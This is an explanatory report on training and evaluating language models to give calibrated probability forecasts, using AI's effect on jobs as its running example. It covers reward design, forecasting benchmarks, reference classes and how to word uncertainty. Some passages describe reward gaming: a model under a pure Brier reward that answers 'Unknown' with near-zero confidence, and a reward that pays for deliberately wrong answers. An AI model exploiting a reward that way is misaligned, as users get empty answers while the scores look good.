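Newer models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wild guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

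c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore gains both by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct and by stating their probability honestly.

The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty has this problem even with the correctness term added. The deliberately wrong answer would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. In a yes-or-no forecast, the question fixes the event, so the model can't switch to an easier answer, and either score is safe to use.

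Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that each depend on two paragraphs, after removing none, one or both of those paragraphs. With the usual reward, the model answered 63.0% correctly and its ECE was 0.37. With the new reward, its ECE was 0.03 and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 for the conventionally trained one and 0.21 for the one trained with the new reward. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide to take the model's stated confidence literally.

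The method also has a limitation, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. A model learns only from the confidence values it produces in training, so if nearly all of them are 90 or 95%, it has little chance to learn that 40% would have received a higher reward.

### Training on real outcomes

Forecasting can provide plentiful rewards for training, because events eventually settle every well-posed question. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collected news up to a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. Their model, Qwen3-32B, received only the earlier news and produced four separate lines of reasoning for each question, each ending in a probability. A second model with access to later news determined the outcome. The reward was the logarithmic score with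 its sign reversed, so higher was better, and training favoured the lines of reasoning that scored above the average of the four.

Suppose the four probabilities are 20, 50, 60 and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −1.61, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.76. Training makes the reasoning behind the 80% forecast more likely and the reasoning behind the 20% forecast less likely, even if the event was a fluke and 20% was the wisest forecast. The luck averages out only over thousands of questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

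Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates up to January 2025, then tested it on forecasts from February 2025 onwards. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model made its ECE slightly worse, at 0.229. Repeated sampling reduces random variation but cannot correct an error that all the samples share.

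In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news articles into about 52,000 open-ended rather than yes-or-no questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model had to give a name and a probability. Rewarding it only for correct names calibrated it so poorly that it scored worse than a model that always stated 0%. With only a Brier-type reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Combining the two rewards reduced these answers to about 4% and gave the best results. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own text, and training on questions without removing these leaks made the model a worse forecaster.

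In an earlier experiment with such training, reported in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.199 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The market prices did better, at 0.151 and 0.043. The gap in calibration was small, so most of the market's lead in Brier score must have come from better discrimination.

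The newest projects train models in conditions closer to real use, but still on short-range forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a model that spent eight consecutive days forecasting open questions and learning from the outcomes as they arrived. Its accuracy, Brier score and calibration improved. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model trained to search for evidence, with market prices hidden, on questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. A forecast made in December 2026 about the end of 2027 covers a period several times longer than 90 days.

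### Rescaling the probabilities

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its numbers afterwards. If events that a model rates at 90% have happened only 75% of the time, the simplest correction is to lower future forecasts of 90% towards 75%. Platt scaling does this with a smooth S-shaped curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither method reverses the order of two forecasts, so both can repair calibration but add practically nothing to discrimination.

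The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator of Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, can change the order of forecasts because its input includes the question as well as another model's forecast. It is a small language model that returns a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread measures how unsure the calibrator is about it. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. A single yes-or-no outcome is equally likely under both distributions, so Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on the spread of human forecasts as well as on outcomes.

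The training set had 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and the test set had 1,614 later ones. The forecasts below came from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated by the model | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

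After correction, the model was better calibrated than the crowd, but its Brier score was still twice as high because the crowd was far better at telling which events would happen. Some of the crowd's advantage probably came from fresher news, since the Polymarket data included prices up to the close of trading. Still, the table shows that a low calibration error alone doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts.

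Forecasting errors also tended to be larger when the calibrator's spread was wider. The confidence that the original models reported when asked about their forecasts had no such steady relationship with the errors.

### Whether calibration carries over

A developer who calibrates an assistant on elections and share prices would like it to be better calibrated on questions about jobs too. Dai and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer with 3,208 questions from Kalshi. They included the model from *Future-as-Label*, so that model has now been tested on four sets of questions.

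| Test questions | ECE before training on outcomes | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from news (Turtel and colleagues) | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Metaculus (Turtel and colleagues) | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Metaculus and Polymarket (Dai and colleagues) | 0.111 | 0.046 |
| Kalshi (Dai and colleagues) | 0.097 | 0.159 |

On Kalshi the training made calibration worse. So did Platt scaling (0.148) and isotonic regression (0.141), while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator improved it to 0.059. A likely reason is that Dai and colleagues' two test sets have different base rates. The untrained model discriminated about equally well on both, but its accuracy was 80% on the first and 61% on Kalshi, which suggests that the first set was much more lopsided, presumably with a large majority of questions resolving no. A correction that pulls forecasts towards "no" will make calibration worse where yes and no are about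 equally common.

A study of biology hypotheses separates ranking ability from calibration more clearly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The hypotheses covered the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic variants linked to human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each field were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses respectably, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but tended to give them too low a probability. Their Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277 were worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. An open model trained with a proper scoring rule reached an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177.

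The researchers then trained the model on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept between 58 and 86% of the improvement in calibration error that training on all three fields had brought, but almost none of the improvement in resolution (10%, 0.4% and −7%). The model had learned a sensible scale for its probabilities, but not what makes a hypothesis plausible in a field it had never trained on. In two of the three fields, its Brier score was still worse than always saying 50%, slightly in one and clearly in the other.

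Igoe and colleagues note that the even split between true and false hypotheses may explain the transfer. The Kalshi result makes this more plausible, since calibration did not transfer to questions with an apparently different base rate. Results from other subjects are also mixed. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on an easier set of mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder set, but corrections fitted on the harder set generally made it worse on the easier one. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no stable gain when a method that predicts confidence from a model's internal activity is transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

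When asked "How will AI change jobs next year?", an assistant trained on other forecasts may therefore avoid absurdly high or low numbers, if such changes happen about as often as the events in its training. Predicting which occupations will change first is a separate skill, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the same training to teach it.

Good overall calibration can also hide poor reactions to news. Igoe and colleagues showed each model the experimental results one at a time and compared each change in its probability with the change that the result justified. All the models overreacted, and even the version with the best Brier score changed its log odds more than twice as much as it should have. An assistant that reads one dramatic article about layoffs before answering could easily make the same mistake.

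### Facts and future events

Companies often report how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy on factual tests. These results are weaker evidence about forecasting than they seem. As Dai and colleagues explain, uncertainty about a fact comes from missing knowledge, and a perfect system would answer every such question with 100% confidence. Uncertainty about the future also comes from chance and from decisions that nobody has made yet. An excellent forecaster might still only be able to give a 25% chance that US unemployment will go above 5% in 2027. So a model can learn to recognise gaps in its knowledge without learning how often events surprise well-informed people.

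Dai and colleagues also tried the true-or-false method from the early work on factual confidence, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers. On forecasts, Llama 3.3 had an ECE of 0.265 with this method and 0.119 when it simply stated a probability. The models reasoned before they answered, and the reasoning tended to push the probability of the final word towards 0 or 100%, which distorts a forecast that should be 60% but does no harm when the answer is certain.

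Calibration on forecasts and calibration on factual questions overlap. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model on forecasts, its calibration also improved on three tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. However, a developer who has only factual tests needs evidence of the reverse, that good calibration on facts carries over to forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore introduces a calibration test made only of Kalshi questions that resolved after the models' training, so a model cannot succeed by remembering the answers.

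### What a probability means for one event

When somebody asks "Will I still have my job next December?", the answer will be yes or no, and the year can't be repeated a hundred times to count the outcomes. An "80% chance" can still mean something, but it isn't a fact about the person in the way that their age is. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces the situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. Höltgen gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted patients by other features could have reached a different number without making a mistake.

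Every person or event belongs to many groups with different base rates, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem. In an invented example, 92% of all employees still have their job a year later, compared with 80% of call-centre staff and 70% of call-centre staff whose employer has just bought an AI agent. Three assistants could give a worker in the last group a 92%, 80% and 70% chance of keeping the job, and all be perfectly calibrated over their users as a whole. The assistant that uses the narrowest group is best at distinguishing people who will keep their jobs from those who won't, as long as the group contains enough people for its base rate to be stable. If only six employers have bought the agent so far, the 70% figure may be mostly noise.

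Höltgen thinks the right method is the one that is calibrated on the kind of cases its users care about, so the problem doesn't need a unique solution. An insurer that covers thousands of workers can use the broad figure because its gains and losses will average out. But the worker has only one job to lose, and Höltgen accepts that this is a real difficulty, since nobody can expect a method to be calibrated on a single case. A good record on similar cases still gives some reason to trust the number, but when so much depends on one outcome, it may be sensible to be more cautious than the probability alone suggests.

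A language model's forecast depends on the wording of the question, the pages a search happened to return and the version of the model. Few users can inspect any of these, so "80%" alone leaves them to guess which group the assistant had in mind. The assistant can name the group in a few more words: "About 80%, going by call-centre staff in general. If your employer has already brought in an AI agent, I would go lower." A worker who knows the employer has no such plans can then adjust the figure.

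## How accurate AI forecasts are, and how far that carries to a year ahead

In the two main public comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval, the best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Both comparisons use precisely worded questions, and most of those scored resolved within weeks or months. The results therefore only partly apply to a chat answer to a broad question like "How will AI change jobs next year?"

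### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made up entirely of questions about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test and releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two similar sites. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in a template from regularly updated data. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would be more frequent than usual before a certain date. Each dataset question calls for up to eight forecasts, with deadlines from 7 days to 10 years away.

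The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable with those from 2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a difficulty-adjusted score that corrects for this. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's own Brier penalty. If the price is 30% and the event happens, the market's penalty is 0.49. A forecaster who gave 40% has a penalty of 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from all forecasters' scores, allowing for how good each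 forecaster is on other questions.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, because noisy data can hide a small gap in either direction.

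The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable as time passes. The institute acknowledged this as the main weakness. It announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### FutureEval

Metaculus' *FutureEval* compares bots and people on the same questions at nearly the same time, so it needs no such extrapolation. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots had 90 minutes for each question. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, were given 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. They could read and discuss one another's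 forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

Metaculus ranks individuals by peer score, which measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than everyone else on the same question. A score of zero is average. Metaculus forms a team from the ten best bots, judged only on questions that the professionals did not answer, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

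The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the team of human professionals gave to what happened. Suppose the bots give an event 63% and the professionals give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.63/0.70) = −10.5. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.37/0.30) = +21.0.

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
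|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −20.03 means that the bots gave the eventual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a 95% interval of about −7 to +6. That interval includes a modest lead for either side but excludes a gap as large as the one in 2025.

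The best individual professionals still outperform the best individual bots. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five bots in the top ten in August, a year after writing that language models could not compete with the best humans. He works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring cup.

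### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the ForecastBench claim within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared a two-year-old snapshot of human forecasters with AI systems that keep improving. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. They normally work in teams, and research has found teams to be more accurate. The company also thinks many of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, have answers that are too easy to look up.

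The objection to the frozen baseline is sound, and only a new round can answer it. The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is partly right. According to Karger and colleagues, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine days, but that is a short time for 200 questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a crowd's median is unfair to the model because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members.

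Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a wide margin. That was true of the results then available, but the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, were much closer. Good Judgment's later *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a live comparison on 16 races, in which its forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Forecast errors for races on the same night tend to go in the same direction, so 16 races are weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions. The comparison also included no AI system.

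### Beating the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model can score well just by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) therefore tested whether each entry beat the market price it had been shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some entries will beat the price by luck. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, looked better than the market, but Dominus estimates that about two would do so by chance alone.

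ForecastBench now converts its scores to an index on which perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. The market-question results on 11 August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

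The models in the first two rows would have done better to copy the price than to adjust it. Dominus also tests Cassi and the superforecasters without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and gets p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. That reason is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute chose it for ranking high on many of the same questions. The superforecasters were the benchmark from the start, but only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

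Failing to beat a market is a mild criticism. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement, and a forecast as good as a busy market's would be good enough for almost anyone. The 51.5 is more worrying for an assistant, because few questions about jobs in 2027 have a market, so the assistant usually has no price to use. When a market price exists, the assistant should quote it and explain any disagreement.

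### From a few weeks to a year

Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of AI forecasts at 365 days, which would be the most useful figure for this subject. ForecastBench collects 365-day forecasts, and those from its first round came due in July 2025. But the results in Karger and colleagues' paper cover only 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, pooled into one score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that most of the resolved questions had the shortest horizons. FutureEval's questions resolve within a season of about four months.

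*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) breaks down accuracy by horizon, but only over days. It compares models' predictions of economic figures with the consensus of forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg. A score of 0 means they are equally accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of a simple statistical method, when the comparison used forecasts from the day before the figures were published instead of the last ones available. GPT-5's score hardly changed. Models that perform similarly at one horizon can therefore differ at another close to it.

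Even the best forecaster will be less accurate a year ahead than a month ahead when random changes accumulate. Suppose an unemployment rate moves at random, with a typical monthly change (standard deviation) of 0.1 points, and the question is whether it will end up at least 0.2 points higher than it is now. After one month the chance is 2.3%. Random changes accumulate with the square root of time, so after twelve months the typical change is 0.1 × √12 = 0.35 points and the chance is 28%. A forecaster who gives these exact probabilities has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.023 × 0.977 = 0.02 at one month and 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20 at twelve. A system with an excellent record on monthly questions could therefore score close to 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, on the same series a year ahead.

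Evidence from human forecasters is only moderately helpful for judging accuracy a year ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* says there are few public, scored forecasts beyond about a year, and found that people tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters did no better overall than subject experts on 38 questions asked in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025. Matching superforecasters may therefore be a greater achievement over a few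 weeks than over three years.

A distant question can also be easier than a near one. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. Before the tournament began, the models named 10 or 11 of the 12 group winners. Shortly before each match, they predicted a home win, an away win or a draw, and were right 63.9% of the time. A strong team can lose one match to bad luck and still win its group. Similarly, it may be easier to forecast whether call-centre employment will fall over the whole of 2027 than whether it will fall in March.

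### From a forecasting system to a chat answer

The AI entries that match top human forecasters do much more work than an ordinary assistant. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, xAI describes giving its model search tools and averaging eight forecasts. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and combines forecasts from several models. If the result is far from the market price, another model reviews it. This review improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

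Metaculus's in-house bots work more like a chat assistant. Each runs a search, gives one model the same short prompt five times and combines the results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring Metaculus Cup. It also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, so it beat nearly all the casual participants but was slightly below the middle of the committed ones. Newer models should do better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems, a smaller gap than he estimated in July.

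It is unclear how far search would close the gap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes good search as arguably the most critical part of forecasting, but *WorldCupArena* (2026), a football benchmark with 13 systems, found that search did not reliably improve match predictions. Search probably helps most when recent news has changed the odds and the model would otherwise miss it, as is often the case with questions about AI and jobs.

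Tournament bots also receive questions that are already fully specified. An assistant asked how AI will "change" jobs must first choose what to predict, and none of these scores measure how well it makes that choice.

### Conditional and causal questions

A union researcher might ask a conditional question, such as "If companies in our industry buy AI agents, will they cut jobs?" Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models on conditional questions about a year before, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

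Earlier results also suggested that models have trouble with conditional forecasts. Half of the original ForecastBench questions for models asked for the probability of a combination of events, such as a stock-market record *and* a recession. Conditional forecasts depend on the same skill, because P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). When Karger and colleagues included combinations in their comparison of people with models from 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130. That was worse than the 0.076 superforecasters would have scored even if someone had simply multiplied their separate forecasts as though the events were unrelated.

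A good conditional forecast may still not answer the researcher's question, which is about what the agents cause. Suppose that agents have no effect on job cuts and that 30% of companies are struggling. Of the struggling companies, 60% buy agents and 50% cut jobs. Of the healthy companies, 20% buy agents and 10% cut jobs.

- Buyers make up 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32% of companies, and 56% of the buyers are struggling. The chance of job cuts given a purchase is 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 32%.
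- Only 18% of the non-buyers are struggling, so their chance of job cuts is about 17%.

Agents have no effect on the risk of job cuts in this example, though they seem to nearly double it. To correct for this, a forecaster estimates the chance of job cuts separately for struggling and healthy companies, with and without agents, and then weights struggling companies by 30% and healthy ones by 70% in both cases. The overall chance is 22% with or without agents.

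Alexander describes how AI could extend this method to many background factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a model. The result would still be wrong if it left out an important factor, and no study has measured how well the method works. Checking it is difficult because only one outcome happens in the real world. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

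### Models that make the same mistakes

When three assistants give the same prediction, their agreement may be only weak evidence that it is right. In the World Cup results, the six models agreed with one another on 76.0% of matches, more often than they were right. A majority vote was right on 65.4%, about the same as always backing the bookmaker's favourite (64.4%). *WorldCupArena* also found that several models missed the same upsets.

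Wang and colleagues attribute the models' agreement to similar training. But the models also had the same briefing on each match and could read the same odds, so competent forecasters would have agreed to some extent anyway. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three results, so a forecaster who has to name one result will rarely choose it, even with perfect probabilities. This partly explains why the models predicted only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred, which the researchers criticise.

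Averaging forecasts adds little accuracy when their errors are similar. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for the error variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single forecast. Averaging six independent forecasts therefore reduces the variance to 17% of its original value, but with a correlation of 0.8 it falls only to 83%, and adding more forecasts can't bring it below 80%. A second assistant is therefore most useful if it draws on different evidence. Adding more forecasts also doesn't make up for lower quality. In FutureEval's summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten.

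### Forecasts about AI itself

The answer to the request about jobs depends partly on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have often underestimated. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

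If the certified proof counts as a yes, the 5% forecast has a Brier penalty of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the maximum of 1. A 50% forecast would have had a penalty of 0.25. But one in twenty events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen. Across twenty such forecasts on unrelated events, the chance that at least one event happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If exactly one does, the average penalty is (0.9025 + 19 × 0.0025)/20 = 0.0475, which is what a calibrated forecaster should expect.

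The miss is still evidence against these forecasters' calibration. Suppose someone was 90% confident that events the forecasters put at 5% happen 5% of the time, and thought the only alternative was that they happen 30% of the time. The proof was six times as likely under the alternative, so that person's confidence should drop to 60%. A few more such misses would make it very low.

Alexander thinks there is such a pattern and points to a long list of similar failures, though some of the experts he consulted disagree. A list of failures leaves out the successes, so it can't show how common failures are. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* made forecasts for the year, including the length of software task that AI could complete half the time. By early March that forecast already looked too low. But in October 2025 Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that models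 would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced likely parity in July, somewhat early but well within the interval.

An assistant answering the question about jobs should therefore allow for faster progress in AI than it would intuitively expect. It should be more cautious about raising its forecast of job losses, because those also depend on employers adopting the technology and reorganising work around it. Models improved faster than forecasters had expected, but AI use in the Census Bureau's survey was growing more slowly than firms had expected.

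## Words, percentages and ranges

A model that has estimated a probability can give the number, translate it into a word such as "likely", or leave it out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to behave. It lists predictions of future states among the reasons for uncertainty. Under the version of 27 October 2025, models should express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them.

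Under the rule, a model with no leading guess can answer "I don't know", and one whose guess might well be wrong can use "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". For uncertain quantities, the model should use round numbers and may give a range. One example is the question of how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are both acceptable, but 127 is a violation. An assistant following the rule could therefore write that call-centre employment will probably fall by 1 to 6%, and would say it is 80% sure of that range only if asked.

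The rule is a guideline, the weakest of the document's five levels of authority. Context alone can normally override a guideline, but the sentence about percentages requires an explicit request. "What are the odds that I lose my job?" presumably counts as one. The call-centre owner who needs a figure for a budget has to know to ask for it, because "How will AI change jobs next year?" is not an explicit request.

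OpenAI has published three versions since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of 18 December 2025 added principles for teenage users and made minor edits, so it almost certainly kept the rule. The notes on the August 2026 version don't mention a change to the rule either. The version of 29 October 2026 is a larger rewrite. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted some defaults and retired most of the detailed style guidance, but still expects models to be truthful about their uncertainty. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a detailed comparison with the August version, does not mention percentages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes the new version as similar to the old one in practice. The rule may well have survived, but these accounts don't show whether it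 did.

Models also do not always follow published rules. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not report a separate figure for this rule.

### What people understand by "likely"

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of national estimates, described the trouble with probability words in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc should be considered "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

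People still disagree widely about what phrases expressing probability mean. When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on such phrases, the answers for "a real possibility" ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Kent proposed giving each word a fixed meaning. "Probable" would stand for 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, similarly defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among people who could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each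 sentence brought the answers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues (2014) later found the same pattern, and the same benefit from adding the range, in samples from 24 countries.

A glossary of probability terms in an assistant's documentation would do little good. Somebody who reads that job cuts are "very likely" will not look the phrase up, and may prepare for a 70% chance when the model's estimate was 95%.

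Language models interpret these words roughly as people do, except that the models' own knowledge affects how they interpret someone else's opinion. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) described a person who was, say, fairly sure of a statement and asked ten models what probability that person had in mind. Seven gave human-like numbers, but the numbers depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. The same could happen when an assistant summarises an analyst who called layoffs "likely", so it is safer to quote the analyst's word than to convert it into a percentage.

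Models also have trouble putting their own uncertainty into words. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistently they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and found that the two matched poorly. A model can give contradictory answers on different attempts and sound equally sure of each.

### Reasons to leave the number out

OpenAI does not give a reason alongside the rule. Three plausible reasons are that percentages sound unnatural in conversation, that they suggest more precision than a forecast has, and that the model may be unable to support them.

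The first is right about how people speak. But Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1993) found that people tend to prefer words for expressing their own uncertainty and numbers when someone else is informing them. A person asking an assistant about next year is the one being informed. Percentages are also already part of ordinary conversation about the weather, because American forecasts have included a chance of rain since the 1960s.

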